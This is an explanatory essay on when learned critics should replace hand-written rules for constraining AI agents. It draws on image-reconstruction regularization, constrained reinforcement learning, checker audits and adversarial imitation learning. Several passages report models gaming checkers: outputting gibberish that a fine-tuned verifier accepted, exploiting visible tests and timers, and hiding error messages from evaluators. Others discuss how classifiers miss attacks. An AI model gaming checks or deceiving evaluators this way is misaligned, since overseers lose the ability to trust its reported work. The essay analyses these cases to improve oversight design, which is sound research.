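# When learned critics should replace hand-written constraints on AI behaviour

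## Rules, critics and the comparison with image reconstruction

Many AI systems now run commands, edit files and send messages on someone's behalf, and their developers limit what they do in two main ways. A *hand-written constraint* is a limit that a person has spelled out, such as a programmatic check, a permission list, a formula, or a penalty for a named event. A *learned critic* is a model trained on examples to score or classify behaviour, and developers use its output to reward, penalise or block that behaviour. Hand-written constraints are easy to inspect but cover only what their writers thought of. Learned critics can also assess cases that nobody listed, though some of those assessments will be wrong.

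Claude Code, a program in which a language model writes and runs software on a user's computer, uses both a hand-written constraint and a learned critic. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the constraint is a fixed list that lets the model read files and search text freely, because those tools cannot change anything. Shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project folder go to a classifier, which decides whether each may run. In one incident, a user asked the model to "clean up old branches", and it moved to delete branches on the remote server. The classifier is meant to block such a step, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. A permission list can allow or forbid the delete command, but it cannot take into account what the user meant.

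The classifier is a slightly impure example of a learned critic, because it is a general-purpose language model that uses its trained judgement to apply a policy people wrote. The classifiers around Fable 5, another Anthropic model, are closer to a pure example. Anthropic describes them as smaller AI systems that detect requests for certain biology tasks. The company then routes those requests to a model that is less capable in biology.

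Either kind of limit can act during training or in use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from a rule, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives mathematics and coding as the usual domains for this, since a program can compare an answer with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers use a model trained on human preferences, or a language model that grades each response against a list of criteria, and training depends heavily on the quality of the grader. Some developers use both rules and learned graders. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to predict how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions, gives a language-model judge nine times the weight of executable checks.

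Once a model is trained and in use, a rule or critic acts as a filter, checking each request, answer or action before it takes effect. Anthropic's Claude Code uses both, applying its "deny" rules before the classifier runs.

### The objective that the two fields share

Researchers in image reconstruction have faced the same choice for years, and they have compared hand-made and learned penalties on the same data, which people who build AI agents have seldom done. Their subject is the *inverse problem*: recovering an unknown, such as an image, from indirect and noisy measurements of it. The usual statement is

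y = Ax + e.

Here x is the unknown image, written as a list of pixel values. A is the *forward operator*, the known process that turns an image into measurements; in computed tomography (CT), it adds up the body's density along each X-ray's path. The noise is e, and y is what the scanner records. The task is to recover x from y.

Simply inverting A often fails. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, list the ways: noise may leave no image that fits the data exactly, a scanner that takes fewer measurements than there are pixels may leave infinitely many, and even where one answer exists a tiny error in y may produce a huge error in x. The standard remedy is to look for the image that does best on two counts at once:

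minimise ||Ax − y||² + λR(x).

The *data term*, ||Ax − y||², is the squared gap between what the scanner would have recorded from a candidate image and what it did record. R is the *regularizer*, a penalty that is smaller for the images we prefer among those that fit the measurements. The positive weight λ sets how much the regularizer counts relative to the data term.

For decades people designed R by hand. The best-known choice is *total variation* (TV), which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Noise makes neighbours differ everywhere, so a noisy image has a high TV. An image made of flat patches has a low one, even if the borders between patches are sharp. A single jump of 10 and a ramp of ten steps of 1 both have a TV of 10. Squared differences would work less well, because they would give the jump 100 and the ramp only 10, so the penalty would blur every edge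 into a ramp.

R can also be a neural network. In *Adversarial Regularizers in Inverse Problems*, Lunz, Öktem and Schönlieb (2018) trained a network as a critic, to give low values to real images and high values to crude reconstructions. They then used it in place of TV without having to change anything else in the formula.

The corresponding objective for an AI system is

maximise task reward − λ·penalty(behaviour).

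Apart from the sign, the terms in the two problems correspond. The task reward measures how well the behaviour meets an outside demand, as the data term does for an image. The penalty, which a person can write or a critic can supply, scores the behaviour by a separate standard. A filter is the extreme case, in which the penalty is zero for permitted behaviour and infinite for the rest.

The likeness goes somewhat deeper than the layout. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, write a single objective for image reconstruction and for what they call alignment, meaning the steering of a generative model towards a reward. They look for a probability distribution p over outputs that maximises

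E[r(x)] − α·KL(p || p_pre),

where E[r(x)] is the average reward, p_pre is the distribution of outputs from the model before steering, KL is a standard measure of how far p has moved from p_pre, and α is a weight. The solution makes each output's probability proportional to p_pre(x)·exp(r(x)/α). Now let r be the negative squared misfit divided by twice the noise variance σ², and set α to 1. For Gaussian noise, the result is exactly the Bayesian answer to the imaging problem, and its most probable image is the one that minimises ||Ax − y||² + λR(x), with R(x) = −log p_pre(x) and λ = 2σ². *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for language models, whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a checkable answer, with the warning that practical training algorithms only approximate it.

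One difference is that in imaging the noise level fixes λ, at least in principle. An AI agent has no equivalent noise level, so someone has to decide how much task performance to give up for a given reduction in bad behaviour. A second difference, described by Uehara and colleagues, is that the reward in an inverse problem is a known likelihood that comes from the physics, while in alignment it is often a model fitted to data, such as human preferences. Evidence from imaging therefore applies most directly to a critic that adds a penalty to a task reward people have reason to trust, and less to a critic that supplies the whole reward.

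### Two pixels and one measurement

In a simple example, an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and an instrument records only their sum. The sum is 10 and there is no noise. In the notation above, A is the row (1 1) and y = 10. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 fits the measurement exactly.

A hand-written preference for equal pixels, R = |x₁ − x₂|, is total variation (TV) for two pixels. Adding it gives the objective a single best answer, (5, 5).

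Suppose instead that someone trains a critic on images in which one pixel is always dark (value 0). Lunz and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions, a perfectly trained critic can give the distance from a candidate to the nearest real image. Here that distance is the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|. The best answers become (10, 0) and (0, 10), which tie.

| Candidate | Misfit to the measurement | Hand-made penalty | Critic's penalty |
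|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| (7, 3) | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| (10, 0) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| (6, 6) | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The measurement rules out (6, 6) but, as the column of zeros shows, gives no grounds for choosing among the four candidates above it. Tuning λ does not help, because each objective reaches zero at its own candidate for every positive λ. A better instrument of the same type would not help either, because this one already has no noise.

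The candidates differ by changes of the form (t, −t), which add to one pixel what they take from the other. These changes make up the *null space* of A, the set of changes to the unknown that leave the measurements unchanged. For example, adding (5, −5) to (5, 5) gives (10, 0), and the instrument still reads 10. The regularizer, whether a person designed it or a network learned it, determines the part of a reconstruction that lies in the null space.

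The rule and the critic both fill in details that the measurement does not supply. If real images do have one dark pixel, (5, 5) is wrong every time, while one of the critic's two candidates is right. If the image is evenly lit, a kind absent from the training set, the critic is wrong every time, with no sign of the error. Which to prefer depends on how well the training images represent the case at hand, and the measurement contains no information about that. The tie between the critic's two candidates causes a further problem. The method of Lunz and colleagues starts from a crude inversion of the measurement, here (5, 5), and lowers the objective step by step. That starting point lies exactly between the two candidates, so a rounding error could determine which one the method returns.

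Agents face the same situation. Suppose a coding agent earns its full task reward when all the tests pass. It can repair the fault or delete the failing tests. Both earn the same task reward, so the choice between them depends on the penalty alone, which must be higher for deleting the tests than for repairing the fault.

### Three kinds of problem

Some reconstruction problems depend on the regularizer much more than others. In *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, published in May, Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026) sort problems by difficulty, which they measure as the greatest distance between any two images that are both plausible and consistent with the measurement.

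In an *ill-conditioned* problem, the null space contains only the zero change, and noise is the only difficulty. Examples include removing grain from a photograph and reconstructing an image from a low-dose CT scan taken from all angles. As the noise decreases, the set of candidates shrinks and the regularizer matters less.

An *identifiable* problem has a real null space, but prior knowledge determines the answer. If 60% of an image's pixels are deleted at random, the neighbouring pixels that remain still allow only one plausible picture, apart from small errors. CT from a reduced number of evenly spaced angles is usually identifiable too.

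A problem is *non-identifiable* if several plausible answers remain however good the measurement is. Denker and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a dog in which a solid box covers the left eye. The visible pixels can't reveal that eye's colour, so any method that fills in a colour has taken it from its training data, and such detail is called *hallucinated structure*.

Denker and colleagues think of these kinds of problem as regions on a spectrum. The same object can fall in different regions, depending on how it is measured and what one may assume about it. The paper's CT scans of a walnut are among the easier kinds with 128 viewing angles but non-identifiable with 8. In the two-pixel image, measuring each pixel separately leaves only noise to deal with. If only the sum is measured, knowing that the pixels are equal settles the answer at (5, 5), but knowing only that one pixel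 is dark leaves two answers about 14 units apart.

Claude Code's classifier shows how the distinction might carry over to behaviour. Before the classifier reads a session, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, so that neither the agent's arguments nor hostile text in a web page can influence the verdict. This deletion has a null space, meaning that sessions that differ only in the deleted parts look identical to the classifier. Often that does no harm. If an agent sends a file of passwords to an outside address because a document told it to, the violation is identifiable without the document, because sending the passwords was against the user's wishes whatever prompted it. In other sessions, the correct verdict depends on the deleted part. When an agent cancels a job by a name the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked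 the name up or invented it. A confident verdict on that point would be unfounded, like the painted-in eye. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to planted instructions.

### Where the comparison breaks

This argument relies on the two problems having the same form, and nobody has established that they are equivalent. The formula shows which term must determine whatever the evidence does not, but it gives no estimate of how often a critic will get this wrong. A result about walnut images applies to agents only to the extent that the conditions behind it also hold for them, and three of those conditions often do not.

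The most basic difference is that behaviour has no known operator A. A CT engineer can derive A from the scanner's geometry and test it on an object of known structure. Anthropic knows what information is withheld from its classifier only because its own engineers chose what to delete. Usually the unknown is what people want, and the data are their actions or ratings. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers preferences from actions, has to assume a model of how preferences produce actions, and that model takes the place of A. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) holds that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be entirely free of error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that ambiguity will also remain, except possibly in very narrow domains.

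*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) comes closest to supplying an A. It models an evaluator who compares an agent's runs but sees only a log of each. In one example, the agent must install software and may add a suffix that hides error messages. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the suffix, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each is. A reward learned from those choices could assign an arbitrarily high value to success with errors hidden, offset it with a low value for success without the suffix, and still match the feedback perfectly. The paper derives the full set of changes to the reward that leave the feedback the same, which is a null space in the strict sense. But the calculation requires the evaluator's beliefs about what produced each log, and these differ from person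 to person.

The next difficulty is that there is often no ground truth for behaviour. In the two-pixel example, a second instrument could settle the question by measuring each pixel, but behaviour often has no equivalent check. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading language models OpenAI's full written specification of how its models should behave, and asked them whether particular responses complied. Any two of the judges agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The scenarios were built to set one value against another, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher, and newer judges might do better. But Zhang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different readings of the specification's principles,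 and a stronger judge would not remove the ambiguity in the text. This objection is much weaker where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding.

The last difference is that people deliberately try to fool safety classifiers, whereas scanner noise is not adversarial. Anthropic acknowledges that users can sometimes trick its classifiers with unusual prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the Claude Code classifier missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, down from 12% before the company strengthened it, and warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. That warning is fair, and a miss rate measured on ordinary traffic would likewise be a poor guide to how often the classifier misses deliberate attacks.

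Training can find and exploit a critic's errors without any malicious intent. This happens mildly in image reconstruction, where the solver also moves towards whatever the regularizer scores well, but it adjusts one image at a time and has to stay close to the measurement. Reinforcement learning changes the model that produces the behaviour, and keeps changing it for as long as the score rises. *Qwen-AgentWorld* keeps its executable checks partly to guard against a model that learns only to raise the judge's score. In the setting of *When Your AIs Deceive You*, if the policy that the feedback favours differs from the truly best one, it must lead the evaluator to overrate it more than the best policy, give up real value to avoid being underrated, or both.

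## Writing the rule first and measuring where it fails

A hand-written constraint usually takes less work to build than a learned critic, so it makes sense to write one first and count its mistakes before deciding whether to replace it. Nobody has to train a critic if the rule is good enough, and if it isn't, its mistakes show what a critic would have to do better.

### Checks and penalties

The simplest rule is a pattern check, which searches text for particular words or characters. A developer might count a reply as a refusal whenever it contains "sorry" or "cannot". This check takes minutes to write, but it also counts "I cannot recommend this book enough" as a refusal.

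In mathematics, a programmatic checker extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a known solution. In software, it runs the program against a set of tests. Many such checks cover only necessary conditions, such as whether a program runs without crashing. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies how to train a model on checks like these, where a failure is evidence of an error but a pass means only that the check found none of the errors it looks for. A list of forbidden commands has the same limitation.

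A penalty term subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever a named event occurs, and the amount is hard to choose. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, every weight produced an agent that complied. When they added the lava requirement, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and still did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. Agents ignored penalties that were too small and failed to reach the goal when penalties were too large.

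### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A *constrained decision process* replaces the weight with a limit. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward R and a cost C. Write π for the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions), J_R(π) for the total reward it can expect, and J_C(π) for the total cost. The problem is then

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The designer chooses the limit d. Roy and colleagues make this easier by setting C to 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, and averaging over steps. The limit is then a frequency, so "in lava at most 1% of the time" becomes d = 0.01.

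To solve the problem, the usual method introduces a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which is never negative, and combines reward and constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

Training then repeats three steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with R − λC as the reward.
2. Run the new policy and measure its cost, J_C.
3. Replace λ with λ + α(J_C − d), or with 0 if that is negative. The number α sets the size of the step.

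Suppose λ is 1, α is 10 and the agent spends 5% of its time in lava. The new λ is 1 + 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 1.4, so the penalty for lava rises in the next round. If the agent's time in lava then falls to 0.5%, λ drops to 1.35 and the agent can focus more on its task. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, interpret λ as the price of violating the constraint. The same update appears in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), which covers agents that see only part of their surroundings.

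With a constrained decision process, somebody still has to decide how often an event may happen, but that is easier to discuss than a weight. However, if the agent is slow to learn how to meet a constraint, λ can grow until training becomes unstable. Roy and colleagues rescale the multipliers to prevent this. The limit also applies only on average, so with d = 0.01 an agent may avoid lava for 99 sessions and spend the whole of the hundredth in it. That may be tolerable in a video game, but not if the event is the deletion of a customer's database. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a stricter limit that must hold at every step, and note that developers often enforce it with a filter outside the agent.

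The multiplier also does not correct a bad definition of the cost. If C leaves out some way of doing harm, the measured cost stays low and the update reduces the penalty.

### Measuring a rule on labelled cases

Suppose people label 1,000 actions from an agent's logs and find 50 of them unacceptable. The rule flags 60 actions, 40 of them unacceptable and 20 acceptable. Its recall is 40/50, or 80%, and its false alarm rate is 20/950, or about 2%. A third of its flags are still mistaken, because acceptable actions are so much more common. The recall estimate is rough because it rests on only 50 unacceptable cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Calculating recall requires labelling actions that the rule let through as well as those it flagged.

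The sample should come from the model that the rule will govern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, recommends measuring both kinds of error on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, because those outputs change. Even a small check can be useful. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model's developers ruled out two of the available mathematics checkers after reading a small set of solutions by hand. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) also recommends searching for inputs that fool a checker before training begins and comparing strict and permissive versions of it.

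Sorting the errors by cause shows which ones another patch could fix. Some are wording gaps, where the rule does not cover a particular way of expressing something. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 because the answer key gave the same quantity in "n choose 4" notation. These gaps are often trivial. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures on answers it was supposed to handle.

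In other cases the rule lacks context. Huang and colleagues also found a checker that rejected 45° when the answer key had π/4. The question asked for an angle, so the two were equivalent, but the checker compared only the answers. Permission lists have the same weakness, as in the remote branches example. Adding patterns will not fix such a rule because it needs another input, possibly one that no simple program can interpret.

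The remaining errors come from deliberate gaming, by a person or by a model that has learned what the rule rewards. As with Claude Code's classifier, ordinary logs are a poor way to estimate how common these errors are.

### A checker satisfied and its purpose defeated

*Specification gaming* means meeting a written objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe a case from an inductive logic benchmark, in which a model sees labelled examples and must find a general rule that explains the labels. The checker tested only whether the answer produced the correct labels, so models trained with such checkers learned to list each example's label instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. When researchers trained a model against the checker, the checker's score and the true score began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap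 was 3.5 points out of 10. A checker designed to close the loophole kept the gap near zero.

Models can game a rule that they were never trained on. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models that had not been trained on the task earned high visible rewards in simple grid worlds but did poorly on safety objectives hidden from them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites reports from METR, which evaluates AI models, that models exploited visible tests and manipulated the timer that measured their performance. A developer who never trains a model on a rule therefore still has to check whether the model games it.

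### Rules and models checking the same answers

Huang and colleagues compared how well rules and language models decide whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution. They took 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, generated two responses to each, and had the language model GPT-4o label all 8,000 responses. To check the labels, two people judged a further sample of 1,000 responses, and their judgements agreed closely with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa was 0.93).

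The researchers then ran three rule-based checkers on the answers of a strong reasoning model. About 99% or more of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules also rejected some correct answers. This report counts those rejections as false alarms, so the false alarm rate is 100% minus what Huang and colleagues call recall, the share of correct answers accepted. The simplest checker had an average false alarm rate of 14%, rising to 22% on the hardest dataset, and the other two averaged 7% to 8%. On general science questions, the three rates ranged from 42% to 65%. The rules also did worse on the answers of stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult to match.

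Model-based checkers recovered many of these losses on fixed data. Among answers that the best-known rule had not accepted, a small general-purpose model accepted 49% of the correct ones, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. Fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples of good judgements raised these figures to 62% and 73%. An existing trained checker, general-verifier, reached 86% and 90%.

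The fine-tuned checker did better than the general-purpose one on fixed data but worse in training. The researchers trained a language model with seven billion parameters, applying the rule first and passing only the answers it rejected to a model-based checker. With the small general-purpose model as the checker, the average score on mathematics benchmarks peaked at 57.3, against 55.0 with the rule alone, and training took about a quarter longer. With the fine-tuned version of that model, the score reached only 55.6. After about 450 steps, the fine-tuned checker's rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers later fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to give answers such as a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the checker accepted as correct.

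| Training data | Score before training | Rule alone | Rule, then general-verifier | Rule, then fine-tuned checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On the science data, the model trained with the fine-tuned checker finished slightly below where it started. Another trained checker, which gives its verdict directly without writing out any reasoning, avoided this failure and stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. The general-purpose checker's good result is less reassuring than it looks, because meaningless symbols fooled that checker 24% of the time in a direct test. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the flaw.

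The value of a better checker depends on the type of answer. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a smaller model on two collections of problems. On the collection with mostly numerical answers, the model averaged 28.67 when trained with a rule as the checker and 30.45 with a strong language model. On the collection whose answers were matrices, sets and other complex expressions, the scores were 16.30 and 31.80. There, training with General-verifier, which had beaten the rule in all three earlier comparisons, lowered the model's score from 13.31 to 9.54. I put more weight on this reversal than on any single score because it suggests that a checker's record on one kind of answer does not reliably predict its value on another.

 

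These results apply to AI behaviour only if the behavioural rule resembles an answer checker, and many rules do not. A checker rejects any answer it can't match to its answer key, so it tends to be too strict, whereas a list of forbidden actions allows anything not on it. Software tests are a closer comparison, and Gupta and Joshi found that their mistakes mostly consist of accepting incorrect code. In one audit of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks.

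### Explicit safety checks in SafeGRPO

Safety has no answer key, but Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, built something like one. They wanted to train models that read both images and text to refuse dangerous requests, including those where a harmless picture and a harmless sentence are dangerous together. Instead of a learned reward model they used explicit checks. The model must label the image, the text and the combination as safe or unsafe, and then either answer or refuse. Its reward is

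format × (0.5 × tag score + 0.5 × behaviour score).

The format term is 1 if a program can read the labels in the required order, and 0 otherwise. The tag score is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. If it is right, the score is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is right. The behaviour score is 1 if the label for the combination is right and the model refuses or answers as it should. A model that mislabels only the text and correctly refuses therefore earns 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875.

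For the larger of two models, the average safety score on attempts to elicit harmful answers rose from 89.28 to 99.02 out of 100. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 21% to 20%, whereas conventional fine-tuning on safety examples raised them to 95%. Average performance on general tasks rose slightly.

The checks are explicit, but the judgement behind them is partly learned. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, and the researchers discarded cases where its safety scores were middling or its confidence was low. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the safety of the results. The program detects refusals by looking for words such as "sorry" and "cannot", so a harmful answer that opens with an apology could be counted as a refusal. The experiment included no reward model trained on the same data, so it supports the claim that explicit checks can work, but not that they work better than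 a learned critic.

### What speaks for rules

People can read a rule and find its faults without running it on thousands of cases. One audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Once known, that fault is easy to describe and test for. A comparable fault in a neural network would be spread over its weights. A rule also needs no training data, although measuring where it fails still takes labelled cases.

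If its version and settings stay fixed, a rule always gives the same verdict on the same input, so developers can reproduce an error and confirm that they have fixed it. Verdicts can change with the settings, as when two configurations of one mathematics library disagreed on about half of a set of equivalent answers. Repeatability also makes a rule easier to exploit. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, randomly reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final accuracy only from about 76% to 72%. In another experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python" lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

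Total variation shows how useful a known bias can be. Suppose the true brightness of four neighbouring pixels is 0, 1, 2, 3, and noise changes the reading to 0, 2, 1, 3. The true values have a total variation of 3 and a squared misfit of 2. The values 0, 1.5, 1.5, 3 have the same total variation but a misfit of 0.5, so they score better on the objective whatever the weight λ, and the smooth slope becomes a step. Researchers call this *staircasing*. *A higher order model for image restoration* (2007) proves for a simple one-dimensional case that it occurs and that adding a term to the penalty prevents it. *A combined first and second order variational approach for image reconstruction* (2012) shows the blocky patterns it leaves in photographs, and notes that total variation performs very well when the image consists of flat patches.

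Someone who knows this can distrust flat patches in a reconstruction of smoothly shaded tissue, or choose another penalty. A rule about behaviour has the same advantage only if it is simple enough to analyse and its writer knows roughly what inputs to expect. A spending limit meets both conditions. A list of 500 suspicious phrases is easy to read, but it is too complicated to analyse, and if it applies to everything an agent might write, its writer doesn't know roughly what inputs to expect.

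### When to stop patching

One sign that a rule has reached its limit is that each patch adds as many errors as it removes. In the example of 1,000 actions, suppose a new pattern catches 5 of the 10 unacceptable actions that the rule missed, but also flags 6 more acceptable ones. The patch might be worthwhile if a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm. But if several patches in a row give the same result, the rule is only exchanging one kind of error for the other. The count should come from fresh cases, because a patch will nearly always look good on the cases that prompted it.

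Gupta and Joshi report an example from software testing in which language models wrote extra tests to block incorrect repairs, but 61.9% of those tests were defective and also rejected the correct repair. Patching worked better in another study they cite, where repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded code, so it is worth looking for a few bad rules before giving up on all of them.

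The other sign is that people can recognise the concept but cannot define it. If two people label the same cases independently, and they agree with each other but often disagree with the rule, the concept is clear enough to learn from examples. On the science questions in the study by Huang and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed on which answers were equivalent, with a kappa of 0.91, yet the best of the three rules accepted only 58% of the correct answers.

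If labellers disagree, a critic trained on their labels will reproduce the disagreement, so the labellers first need to settle what they mean by "unacceptable".

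## Learning the critic from demonstrations

People can often demonstrate good behaviour that they cannot define. *Imitation learning* trains an agent on demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task. The expert may be a person or another trained agent. Nobody has to label unacceptable behaviour, but the recordings contain only acceptable behaviour, so a critic that learns from them has to infer what is unacceptable from what the expert did not do.

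The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the agent to predict the expert's next action. It produces no critic, and the agent's errors compound because a single wrong action can put it in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

### A discriminator as the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained the agent against a *discriminator*, a learned critic that tells two sources of examples apart. Each example is a situation together with an action. The discriminator estimates D, the probability that the example came from the expert and not from the agent. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, in which D is the probability that it came from the agent.) Training repeats five steps:

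1. Let the agent act, and record each situation and action.
2. Train the discriminator to give values near 1 to the expert's examples and near 0 to the agent's.
3. Reward the agent with −ln(1 − D) for each action.
4. Update the agent by reinforcement learning, in a small step because the estimates are noisy.
5. Return to step 1, since the agent now behaves differently and the discriminator is out of date.

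The best possible discriminator has a simple formula. Its training objective is the average of ln D over the expert's examples plus the average of ln(1 − D) over the agent's. Write p_expert and p_agent for the density of one particular example in each source, meaning how common it is there. That example contributes

p_expert · ln D + p_agent · ln(1 − D).

The slope of this expression with respect to D is p_expert/D − p_agent/(1 − D). It is positive when D is small and negative when D is large, so the maximum is where the slope equals zero:

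D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_agent).

If the expert's density for an action is 0.08 and the agent's is 0.02, D is 0.8 and the reward is −ln(0.2) = 1.61. The agent takes this action less often than the expert does, and the high reward encourages the agent to take it more often.

| Expert's density | Agent's density | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 1.61 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
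| 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The score therefore measures relative frequency, not acceptability. A harmless action gets a low score if the agent takes it much more often than the expert does. If the agent ends up matching the expert exactly, D is 0.5 for everything it does, so the finished discriminator makes a poor filter. If neither the expert nor the agent has ever taken an action, the formula gives 0/0. A real network still returns a number for that action, but no example supports it.

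Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, using trained agents as the experts. The method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. Cloning needed less data on one simple reaching task.

The method can learn from as few as 200 recorded steps by the expert, but may need 25 million steps of practice by the agent, according to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018). The paper's version cut the practice by a factor of about ten, mainly by reusing old experience. The reduced amount is feasible in a simulator, but not for an agent that has to practise on customers' accounts.

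### A robot dog and thirteen style terms

A simulated four-legged robot that earns reward only for moving at the requested speed learns to vibrate its legs against the ground. This works because the simulator is inaccurate, but the vibration would damage a real robot. Engineers usually prevent it by adding hand-written penalties.

*Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compared a discriminator with one such hand-made reward, designed by other researchers. The reward had 13 terms for the style of movement. Most penalised faults such as bouncing, tilting, large motor torques, abrupt changes of action, collisions, joints beyond their limits and hard footfalls. Another rewarded long steps. The terms' weights ranged in size from 10 to 0.00000025.

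The discriminator replaced all 13 terms. Its training data were 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd, which the researchers converted to the robot's joints. It looked at pairs of successive body positions and learned to output 1 for the dog and −1 for the robot. The style reward was

max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²],

which is 1 when D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1. The researchers gave this a weight of 0.65 and added it, with a weight of 0.35, to a hand-written task reward for matching the requested speed and rate of turn.

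The table below gives results in simulation. Energy use here is the *cost of transport*, which is power divided by weight times speed.

| Requested speed (m/s) | Speed with discriminator | Speed with 13 terms | Energy use with discriminator | Energy use with 13 terms | Energy use with no style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
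| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The policy trained with the discriminator used 21% to 32% less energy than the one trained with the 13 terms. Both policies missed the requested speed by about 0.06 m/s on average, the first by going too slowly and the second by going too fast. The discriminator-trained policy also worked on a real robot. When the requested speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, the robot changed from a pace to a canter without any hand-written rule about gaits.

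This is good evidence that a discriminator can replace a long list of style terms, but it comes from a comparison with only one hand-made reward. Escontrela and colleagues attribute part of the energy saving to the efficient gaits that dogs have evolved, so worse demonstrations would probably have produced a smaller gain. Some hand-tuning also remained, such as choosing the two weights. A penalty for exceeding a joint limit applies to every violation, whereas the discriminator discourages violations only because the dog's movements do not contain them.

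The result carries over to an AI agent only if the demonstrations show the quality the rules were meant to produce and the task has a separate reward that people trust. A coding agent's working style, such as making small edits and testing them often, might meet both conditions. A ban on a rare, catastrophic action would not, because a short sample of good work contains almost no evidence about that action.

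### Irrelevant differences

A discriminator can use any difference between the expert and the agent to tell them apart, including differences irrelevant to the task. This problem gets worse as the agent improves, because only the irrelevant differences remain.

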